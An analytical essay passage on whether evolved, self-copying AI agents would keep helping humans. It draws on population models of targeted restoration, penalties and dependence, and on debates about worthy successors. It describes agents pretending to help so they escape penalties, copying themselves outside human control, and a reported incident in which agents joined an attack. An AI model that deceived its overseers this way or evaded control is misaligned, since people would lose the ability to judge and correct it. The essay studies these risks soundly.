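| Targeting accuracy s | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | At 10% | At 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a lineage that depends entirely on people stops helping them once people's accuracy falls to about 86 percent. If people are perfectly accurate, a lineage stops helping them once its own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what they provide.

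If people restore all agents equally, selection favours agents that don't help people at all, however much their lineage depends on people. Agents that make people richer or more numerous may increase support for AI in general, but their competitors receive that support too, without doing any of the helping. The main flaw in Butler's guess is that, although a dependent machine benefits from having people around, a machine that leaves others to look after them outcompetes the machines that do.

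People can also reward helpers in normal times, for example with computing power or money. Let B be the size of the reward as a share of a copy's normal yield. If r·B is at least c, the expected reward covers the cost of helping, and selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of targeting in place of relatedness.

Smaller rewards also have a large effect. At 95 percent accuracy and without self-repair, a reward of 5 percent of yield raises the share of helpers from 15 to 31 percent, and a reward of 9 percent raises it to 100 percent. Rewarding help as it happens therefore works much better than promising a rescue every fifty generations. Customers already do something similar when they pay for AI services, though a sale promotes helpful agents only if the buyer can tell help from something that looks like it.

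### How dependence wears away

A lineage can spend resources on its own repair instead of on helping people. In the example with 95 percent accuracy, a copy that helps gives up 10 percent of its yield and raises its expected restoration by 0.9·h_H, or 0.09·h_H per percent of yield. If a percent spent on backup servers or repair tools raises expected restoration by more than that, selection favours spending on those instead. The lineage then abruptly shifts about 1.5 percent of its total yield from helping people to its own repair.

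Dependence can also fade without any such investment, because a growing AI population has to share the restoration people can offer. If people can restore a million copies and the lineage can save 1 percent of its copies by itself, helping stops being worthwhile at about 13 million copies, assuming 95 percent accuracy.

Whether helping ever returns depends on whether the lineage can grow without people. If it can, its population eventually stays too large for selection to favor helping. In the model, this takes surprisingly little self-repair. With 50 percent growth per normal generation and a shock every fifty generations, a lineage grows by a factor of more than 400 million between shocks, so it keeps growing even if it can save only one copy in 100 million at each shock without human help. The model leaves out the limited supply of computers, which real lineages would exhaust long before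 growing that much. Spreading human support over more copies also probably weakens some kinds of support less than others. A software patch can repair any number of copies, whereas each replacement chip can go to only one machine.

### Why people might stop checking

Targeting support takes effort, since somebody has to find out which agents are helping. Lo and Zhao therefore let humans evolve as well. Careful humans make the effort to direct their support to helpful agents, while indiscriminate ones support helpful and self-directed agents equally. If all humans benefit equally from the helpful agents, selection eliminates the careful humans, because only they spend effort on targeting.

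Careful humans can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only when there are already enough of them. In the running example without self-repair, if careful humans are right 95 percent of the time, about 79 percent of humans have to be careful before selection favours any helping. Below that point, being careful puts a human at a disadvantage and brings no benefit.

This would happen too slowly in human genes to matter. If being careful lowered people's growth by 5 percent per generation, a population that was 99 percent careful would need about 65 generations, or some 1,600 years, to fall below 79 percent careful. The model is more worrying as a description of companies, because they can drop an expensive check within a month if their competitors don't perform it. A law or a contract can also make companies share the cost, which isn't possible for the humans in the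 model.

### Enough help for humans to survive

Selection may favour some helping but too little for people to survive alongside the agents. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

γ + Λ·[f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

per human generation. Here γ is growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit of helpful activity and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. The exposure Λ rises with the number of AI copies per human.

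If exposure can grow without limit, human growth eventually depends only on whether f·β₊ exceeds (1 − f)·β₋. If 15 percent of copies help, each helper has to do nearly six times as much good as a self-directed copy does harm. If helpers do less than this and the AI population can outgrow humans without human support, the human population in the model shrinks toward zero.

Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of parameters from wide ranges and checked how often selection favours enough helping. Even with no self-repair, this happened in 2.4 percent of combinations. With a reward of 20 percent of yield, it happened in 36.4 percent. These percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because nobody knows the realistic ranges, especially for the frequency of shocks. The comparison supports the earlier point that rewards in normal times matter more than rescue.

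The outcome can also depend on luck when a larger human population can restore more. As the human population grows, helping becomes more valuable to agents that can partly repair themselves, and more helping lets the population grow further. If the population shrinks, helping becomes less valuable, and less helping makes the population shrink further. Helping reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 simulations run from the same starting point. In one of the two simulations that Lo and Zhao show in detail, five shocks struck in the first human generation and humans flourished. In the other, only one shock struck, the AI population grew faster, and humans declined.

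In this model, agents that cannot repair themselves at all cannot wipe humans out. As humans become fewer, they restore fewer copies after each shock, so the AI population collapses and humans recover. In the simulation of this case, the AI population then grew again. Complete dependence therefore protects humans from extinction, but not from a long series of disasters.

### Penalties and what happens when they end

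So far, nobody in the model controls copying directly. Lo and Zhao also consider people who cut the replication of any agent that they judge to be self-directed. Suppose helping costs an agent 10 percent of its offspring, pretending to help costs 15 percent, and copying itself through channels that people don't control costs 20 percent. The judges are wrong 10 percent of the time. Relative to an unpunished self-directed agent, each type then leaves this many offspring:

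| Penalty | Self-directed | Helping | Pretending | Escaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

If the penalty is weak, agents still benefit from self-direction. A very strong penalty favours pretending to help, because the judges sometimes punish real helpers by mistake and never punish a good pretender. Helping is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent, and if the judges are wrong more than about 27 percent of the time, no penalty can make it the best strategy.

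Better judges widen this range, but not if pretending to help is easier than helping, as it was for the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114. Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation speed suggests that capable agents would make this worse. When agents search for improvements with a faulty evaluator, searching harder leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance rises.

Control also requires people who can manage without the AI they are judging. Lo and Zhao assume that this independence is a disadvantage in ordinary times and helps people only when AI systems fail. If failures become rare, selection favours people who rely on AI, and they can impose only weaker penalties on it. More reliable AI could therefore leave people less able to control it.

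Suppose control works for a while and then ends. If people also stop telling agents apart, and helping reduces an agent's reproduction by 5 percent per generation, the ratio of helpers to self-directed agents falls to about 8 percent of its initial value within 50 AI generations. With accurate targeting, the decline is much slower and stops at the share of helpers that selection favours. In three simulated cases, an average of at least 87 percent of behaviour was still helpful over the first 50 AI generations after control ended, but the long-run shares were 48, 38 and 20 percent. Under the simulation's assumptions, 20 percent was too low for humans to survive. Good behaviour soon after people give up control is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

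Agents that learn during their lives might keep good habits for longer. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that counts how often its environment has rewarded each kind of behaviour, and chooses each kind in proportion to its count. If the agent has seen a rule rewarded 100 times, it breaks the rule a fifth of the time after 25 experiences of the opposite kind, and half the time after about 100. Agents that forget old experiences change sooner.

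### Doubts about the assumptions

The insurance argument works only if the copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of the same model in the same situation may well do the same thing. Lo and Zhao work out the opposite extreme, in which all copies make the same choice in each generation. Selection then favours either helping every time or never helping. In the running example without self-repair, the accuracy people need rises from 86 percent to about 99.4 percent. If people are perfectly accurate, self-repair at 0.6 percent of human capacity, rather than 20 percent, is enough to end helping.

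Real agents are probably somewhere in between. The agents in the July 2026 incident did not all act alike. Only some joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Brennan and colleagues note that the investigators also recorded refusals and restraint. But the agents were also exchanging messages, which tends to make behaviour more uniform. Since a standard of 86 percent is demanding and one of 99.4 percent is almost impossible to meet, the assumption about how alike agents act deserves more testing than any other in the model.

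Shocks are another weak point. They have to hit a whole lineage at once, and copies that nobody restores have to be lost for good. Ordinary outages don't qualify, and there is no record of true shocks from which to estimate p. An agent that keeps backups with several cloud companies also makes such shocks rarer and increases its own ability to repair itself. These protections take fewer resources than helping people, which is a reason to expect less help than the table gives.

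Faster evolution can lower the ceiling on helping, p/c, because a shock is less likely in any one generation. With three-month generations, a p of 0.02 means one shock every twelve and a half years on average. If generations last an hour and shocks are no more frequent, p falls to about 0.00001, and the ceiling falls almost to zero unless the cost of helping per generation also falls. That cost might fall if copies persist from hour to hour and helping only slows their growth a little, but it won't if every copy has to compete to survive again each hour.

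Lo and Zhao also acknowledge that most of their results assume that behaviour adjusts immediately to its new optimum. In the example with perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage with 20 percent helpers outgrows one with 50 percent by only about 1.2 percent per generation, so if it starts out a thousand times rarer, it needs some 570 generations on average to catch up. By then the optimum may have shifted because the human population or its accuracy has changed. Agents that learn or redesign themselves would adjust faster, whether towards more helping or less.

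The equation for human growth is the least certain part of the model. It assumes that self-directed agents do harm, so the model can't be evidence that they would. If such agents kept to themselves, β₋ would be zero and people would need no help from AI to survive. The harm may also have a limit, and if it stays below the growth that humans manage on their own, humans survive in the model even when no agent helps. But growth in numbers is a crude measure of how people are doing, because a population can grow while its members lose most of their freedom.

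I would therefore trust the model's directions more than its thresholds.

### Humans and AI as a single individual

Lo and Zhao treat humans and agents as separate populations that trade with each other. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers a closer relationship, in which selection acts on humans and AI together. Its model case is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. One became the nucleus and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy. In the human-AI version, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

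Growing dependence on humans isn't enough to make agents evolve to benefit them. Human-AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce as pairs and pass on their traits. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposed a simple way to arrange this, by copying the algorithms on parents' devices to the devices their children receive.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares this with two other possibilities. The first is large AI systems that companies keep retraining, like today's language models. These can change which people do well, but they produce no lineage of human–AI pairs. The second is AI lineages that copy themselves, which could form partnerships with people as separate species do. Rainey expects conflicts of interest in that case, which the partners would have to contain through policing, sanctions or choice of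 partner. Lo and Zhao's targeted restoration is one such sanction, and their results give some idea of how accurate it has to be.

An AI that passes only from parents to children would depend much more on its humans, because it leaves no copies if they have no children. Selection would then favour AI that keeps its humans alive and fertile, but not necessarily AI that respects their wishes. For example, it might persuade people to have children they don't want.

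The tie between an AI's reproduction and its owner's is also easy to break. Suppose an AI normally gets two copies through its owner's children and can get others by being recommended to friends. A variant that leads its owner to have one fewer child but gets two friends to adopt it leaves more copies. Software is easy to share, so strict inheritance within families would need constant enforcement. And if the AI goes through dozens of generations for each human one, variants that serve themselves have many chances to spread before selection among families can act against them.

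None of this has happened yet. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out conditions and does not predict that humans and AI will meet them. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) adds that a human and an AI could become one unit of selection without becoming one mind. Shi finds memory aids and stable shared routines in current use, but no evidence that a human and an AI jointly maintain and revise a common picture of events.

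Rainey suggests businesses may already provide good conditions for humans and AI to merge in this way. A company's routines and training methods might become part of an AI system that someone can copy to a new site, where it recruits new staff. The copies would resemble the parent company, and the market would select among them. Rainey expects people in such companies would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the AI's routines.

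According to Rainey, having created the AI would not protect people in a merged individual, because selection does not depend on where the parts came from. The ancestor of mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Hochberg calls a transition of this kind "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more stable forms of life. That is more reassuring about the whole than about the parts. By Lo and Zhao's measure, growth in numbers, the mitochondria did extremely well despite these losses.

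## Other reasons evolved agents might or might not care about their creators

Mitochondria have lasted for more than a billion years because complex cells need them. Agents that no longer needed people would not leave more copies of themselves by treating people well, so if they cared about their creators, it would have to be for some other reason. Caring here means giving people's interests some weight even when what happens to people doesn't affect how many copies the agent leaves.

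### Parents and offspring

For the purposes of selection, an evolved agent's parents are the agents it descends from. The people who started the evolutionary process are not its relatives, even if they think of themselves as its parents.

Even real offspring have interests that conflict with those of their parents. The biologist Robert Trivers worked out why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose a mother can keep nursing her young, which improves its prospects by b but reduces what she can do for later offspring by c. She is equally related to all her offspring, so selection favours mothers that stop once c exceeds b. The young animal is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so selection favours young that demand milk until c exceeds 2b. If the later offspring have a different father, the limit is 4b. In general, the young animal does best to stop when

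c > b/r

where r is its relatedness to the siblings who would pay the cost. As r approaches zero, the limit grows without bound. An agent that takes electricity or processors from people is in this position, because kinship sets no limit on how much its gain may cost them.

Whether offspring help their parents depends on what that help achieves. Parent and child are equally related to each other, but a meal that saves a child may lead to several grandchildren. The same meal given to a mother who can no longer breed leads to no further offspring, unless she helps to raise her grandchildren. Care therefore goes mainly to descendants. Heylighen predicts that, at the most basic level, an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring.

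Animals sometimes attach themselves to the wrong parent. Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed him because newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, which is nearly always their mother. Evolved agents might have a similar rule, such as protecting whatever supplied their first processor time, and in the early generations that would be people. But if protecting people began to reduce how much the agents reproduced, variants with a more selective rule would replace the others.

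Many people look after elderly parents who can no longer do anything for them, and most cultures teach that they should. Agents could inherit a norm like this from people without sharing their genes.

### Inherited culture

An agent descended from a language model starts with a good deal of human culture. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects even AIs whose goals differ from their makers' to share human social and moral concepts.

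Text also passes on values better than a list of rules would. Heylighen points out that most human values are implicit, so nobody can write them all down. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, but didn't specify that he also wanted to eat and to hug his family. A language model is trained on text about many people who want food, family and gold at the same time, so nobody has to tell it how to weigh them.

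But these values may not last. Heylighen distinguishes the "acquired preferences" of language models from the "inherent values" of organisms. A model learns its preferences from descriptions, and they become active when the situation in the prompt evokes them. It has nothing like hunger or pain to keep them active the rest of the time.

Selection would probably preserve human concepts for longer than human norms. An agent that deals with people has to understand promises, ownership and blame, whether it means to respect them or exploit them, but it doesn't have to follow the norm against harming its makers.

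A norm can disappear even if following it doesn't put agents at a disadvantage. If rewriting removes it from 1 percent of copies in each generation and nothing restores it, 37 percent of agents still have it after 100 generations. Fewer than 1 percent have it after 500 generations, which take three weeks at one hour each.

Agents that keep using the same language model have some protection, because the model may put human norms back when it rewrites their prompts. Suppose that agents with the norm leave a fraction s fewer offspring than agents without it, and that the model restores the norm in a fraction v of the offspring that lack it. Once some agents have lost the norm, selection keeps reducing its share and the model keeps raising it. The two balance when the share is v/s, or 100 percent if v is at least as large as s:

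| Cost of the norm (s) | Restored in 0.1% of offspring | In 1% | In 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |

So a fixed model could indefinitely preserve norms that reduce fitness only slightly, while norms that reduce it a lot would become rare. Nobody has measured v for any norm about creators. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, selection for short answers outweighed any tendency the model had to elaborate its prompts.

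This protection would weaken once agents trained new models on text that agents had written. If a norm had become rare among the agents, it would also be rare in the training data, and the new model would restore it less often. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined in their self-training experiments, which is a warning that this could happen.

It is also unclear which human norms an agent would apply to its creators. Human writing includes the teaching that children should honour their parents, but also *Frankenstein*, accounts of slave revolts and many stories about robots that turn on their makers. An agent that regarded people as its former owners could find many credible human arguments that it owed them nothing.

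### Moral truths and the independence of goals

Agents might also come to respect people by thinking about morality themselves. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if some moral claims are objectively true, as moral realism holds, open-ended search may be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgements as people.

But agents would have to find these truths, and it isn't obvious that evolution would help. Correct beliefs about arithmetic or the weather usually help an agent reproduce, while correct moral beliefs may not. Charles Darwin remarked in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street argued against moral realism on similar grounds. She argued that whatever the moral truth was, selection would have given people feelings that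 helped them reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those feelings matched it. Realists can reply that people can correct their starting points by reasoning, as mathematicians have gone far beyond anything that helped their ancestors find food. If moral reasoning works like mathematics, agents with very different instincts might still reach the same conclusions, but people agree much more about mathematics than about morality.

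An agent might know the moral truth and still not care about it. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them. It might understand that its goal is trivial and that harming people is wrong, without this changing what it wants.

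Ecoffet and colleagues think the orthogonality thesis has fairly strong philosophical support, although people seem able to override their inborn desires to some extent. The thesis is a good reason not to rely on intelligence alone to make agents kind. But it doesn't help much in predicting what evolved agents will want, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and evolution doesn't produce those combinations at random.

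Heylighen argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb values and knowledge from the same texts. That is a fair description of how they start out, but later changes can affect their values and knowledge separately. For example, the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested came to refuse far fewer harmful requests, although it presumably still knew what malware does.

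Even agents that found the moral truth and acted on it might not protect people. A moral theory that counts all minds equally might favour giving the Earth's resources to many more, happier agents. An essay from Forethought about handing important moral decisions to AI discusses "potentially alien truths" and whether AI would reflect enough on ethics.

Humans evolved and can reason about morality, so their treatment of other animals is the closest thing to a test of whether such agents would care about outsiders. Most people agree that animal suffering matters, yet humans kill more than 70 billion land animals a year for food. But nearly every country has outlawed slavery, and moral argument played some part. Reasoning seems able to extend concern to outsiders, but it has done so slowly and incompletely, especially where concern requires sacrifice and the outsiders cannot argue for themselves.

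Ecoffet and colleagues would like researchers to study how inevitable human morality was and which selection pressures make something similar more likely. Simulated worlds could help, since experimenters can run them many times under different conditions. These experiments could at least show when agents evolve to cooperate with one another. It is harder to show that they would also cooperate with creators who have nothing to offer, because the experimenters would have to appear in the simulated world in some form.

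### Reciprocity between creators and creations

An agent might respect its creators because it would want its own creations to respect it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discusses this kind of reasoning in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He calls an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its operators want.

Christiano starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing, largely because he would want their help if the situation were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens, and thinks an AI whose goals differ from ours might be in a comparable position.

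He then describes a plan that he admits is implausible and even "completely insane". People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then show its members the real world and hand control to them. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would all exchange homes, which seems better than each of them running a 10 percent risk of extinction by trying to build an aligned AI.

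Selfish civilisations would accept new homes and keep their old ones as well. To solve this problem, Christiano proposes that the creators test the simulated civilisation first. They would hand over control only if its members would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated, after a similar test. If one civilisation in ten passes, the creators need ten attempts on average.

The members of a civilisation can't be sure that they are not in such a test themselves, which gives even selfish ones a reason to be kind. Let q be the probability that they are being tested, V the value of passing and k the cost of being kind. If kind civilisations pass with probability a, and unkind ones with probability e, kindness pays when

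q·(a − e)·V > k

With q at 1 percent, a at 90 percent and e at 50 percent, passing has to be worth more than 250 times what a civilisation gives up by being kind. If unkind civilisations pass as often as kind ones, this reason to be kind disappears. Christiano acknowledges that the argument depends on how accurate the test is and whether a civilisation could appear kind and then break the deal.

Accuracy is hard to achieve because a complete simulation of the other civilisation would have to include the simulations that it runs. A civilisation could therefore only completely simulate one with less computing power than its own. Christiano suggests instead simulating individuals and groups as they make the important decisions. For humans, he thinks this might never require a population of more than 100,000. But it would be difficult to predict what a whole society will do from such samples,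 particularly if its members suspected a test. Even without such suspicion, Ofria's programs in Avida passed a much simpler test.

The argument also mainly concerns how an agent treats its own creations. An agent passes the test if it is willing to treat them well, but it might still neglect the people who made it. To extend the golden rule to those people, it would have to imagine being a creator who has just lost control. Some agents might do so. Others might conclude that they should cooperate only with those strong enough to reciprocate, which would no longer include people who had given up control.

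Selection is another difficulty for this argument. Unless a test exists, agents that behave well in case somebody is testing them leave fewer copies than agents that ignore the possibility. In an ecosystem scenario, the argument would therefore keep influencing behaviour only if new agents kept accepting it, even though selection favoured those that did not.

### How creators treat their creations

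Whether agents think they owe their creators anything may depend on how the creators have behaved. Stanisław Lem took up this question in "Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve"), a story in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*), a collection mainly of reviews of imaginary books. *The New Yorker* printed the story in 1978 as "The Experiment", and Farmer and Belin recommend it for its treatment of the ethical problems in artificial life.

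The imaginary book is by a Professor James Dobb, who creates conscious "personoids" inside a computer. He can prepare a world for them in a couple of hours. They develop language best in groups of four to seven, and their surroundings take definite form only as they act. The personoids know nothing about Dobb. They develop a theology and argue about whether a creator exists and what he owes them. Damon notes in *The Refusal* that they also argue about what kind of existence is worth having.

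One personoid argues that a creator who wanted them to believe in him could have given them proof. Since he didn't, he would be unjust to punish them for doubting or to demand their love. The personoid says they should treat one another decently for their own reasons and owe the creator no service. Dobb listens and thinks they are right. He could add an afterlife to the program and reward the believers, but he would consider that disgraceful. He also knows that the university will one day stop paying for the electricity, and he intends to put off the end of their world for as long as he can.

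Lem applied the same standard to the real world. Rothfork's *Lem* quotes him as saying he was an atheist "for moral reasons", because a creator can be judged by his creation and the world seemed to him so painfully put together.

Such a judgement may not favour the people who evolve agents. A process that kept a million agents running and replaced all of them every hour would delete almost nine billion in a year, more than the number of people alive. This may not matter if the agents feel nothing, and even a conscious program might lose little when exact copies survive. But Dobb's personoids are conscious individuals, and an experimenter selecting for intelligence may not know when the agents begin to resemble them.

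Treating agents better can conflict with keeping control of them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, by Bradley and Saad (2024), argues that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat. Many of the precautions a breeder needs, such as confining agents, testing them under false pretences and deleting the ones that fail, would be serious wrongs if the agents were persons.

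Good treatment may not earn much gratitude either. People probably evolved gratitude and resentment because these feelings helped them deal with partners they would meet again. Agents that no longer depended on people would have no such use for them, though they might still pick them up from human text. The agents might also regard the start of the experiment as prehistory, while their creators still expected thanks or forgiveness for what they did then. If each generation lasted an hour, a thousand generations would pass in about six weeks, and the first agents would be as many generations removed from the latest ones as people of the last ice age are from us.

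The creators' conduct might still matter as evidence. An agent that follows the golden rule may consider how people behaved when they had the power, and would view them more favourably if they had behaved decently. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) appeals to future AIs more directly. It is a letter asking them to be "nice" to life on Earth, and the plan is to preserve it on a blockchain. Its introduction raises the questions of which arguments for niceness might be impartial and whether minds with radically different concepts and values could understand them. A letter takes little effort, so it may be worth trying, but it can only influence agents that already care about reasons of this kind.

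### Worthy successors

Some people think that the loyalty of evolved agents matters less than whether they are worth creating. Farmer and Belin note that no species has lasted forever and see no reason why humans should be an exception. They write that artificial life may make humans the first species to create its own successor. They hope for "glorious, enlightened creatures" and consider it shallow anthropocentrism to reject artificial life without deeper thought. The best-known expression of this view is the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which presents intelligent machines as humanity's descendants by culture instead of by genes. Taylor and Dorin raise the related possibility that machines able to reproduce and evolve are the most promising way for intelligence to survive in the far future.

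Farmer and Belin compare the change to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which the children of Earth develop telepathy and become a collective mind far beyond their parents. The parents are proud of what their children will achieve and sad that they can't take part. The novel is a strange choice for a hopeful comparison, because the parents' generation is the last, and the children destroy the Earth when they leave.

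Barnett defends a less drastic version. He considers it largely arbitrary to rank human values above AI values, since he also disagrees strongly with many humans. He would let AIs with different goals have some control over the future, much as he would human children. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* adds that people who expect such AIs to create almost nothing of value are often picturing the paperclip maximiser. This criticism is reasonable when the agents descend from language models, which start out with much more varied interests. It applies less to their distant descendants, which might have kept only the interests that helped them spread.

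Christiano takes the successor view seriously but thinks the comparison with children proves little. People also create companies, and an AI might resemble an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its equivalent of profit. He separates whether an AI deserves kindness from whether it wants good things. People might owe an agent decent treatment and still have no reason to let it run the world. They could easily confuse the two questions if developers optimised AI to seem sympathetic, or if selection favoured sympathetic-seeming agents because people protect agents they like.

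Christiano would consider an AI a good successor only if he preferred giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9. Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that the flourishing of unaligned AI would recover about 25 percent of the value people lose by failing to align it. If that were the average, handing control to a typical unaligned AI would make sense only if the chance of building an aligned one was below 25 percent.

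Even this calculation mostly leaves out what would happen to people on Earth, because Christiano is mainly concerned with what successors would do with the rest of the universe. An agent could fill other galaxies with art and friendship after taking the Earth's resources from everyone alive today. Calling it a worthy successor would be little comfort to them, and many people would say that taking those resources made it unworthy.

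The successor view also depends on people being able to choose the successor. Farmer and Belin accept this, so they want people to shape the first artificial organisms while they can. In an open ecosystem, the lineages that copy themselves best take over, and they may have no art, friendship or even consciousness if these don't help them spread. Someone who cares only about the quality of the successors therefore has almost as much reason to keep control of reproduction as someone who wants them to be loyal.

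Christiano would prefer to build an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. People who keep control can spend longer working out which successors they want, and can still hand it over later. If they hand over control and then discover a mistake, correcting it is up to the successors.
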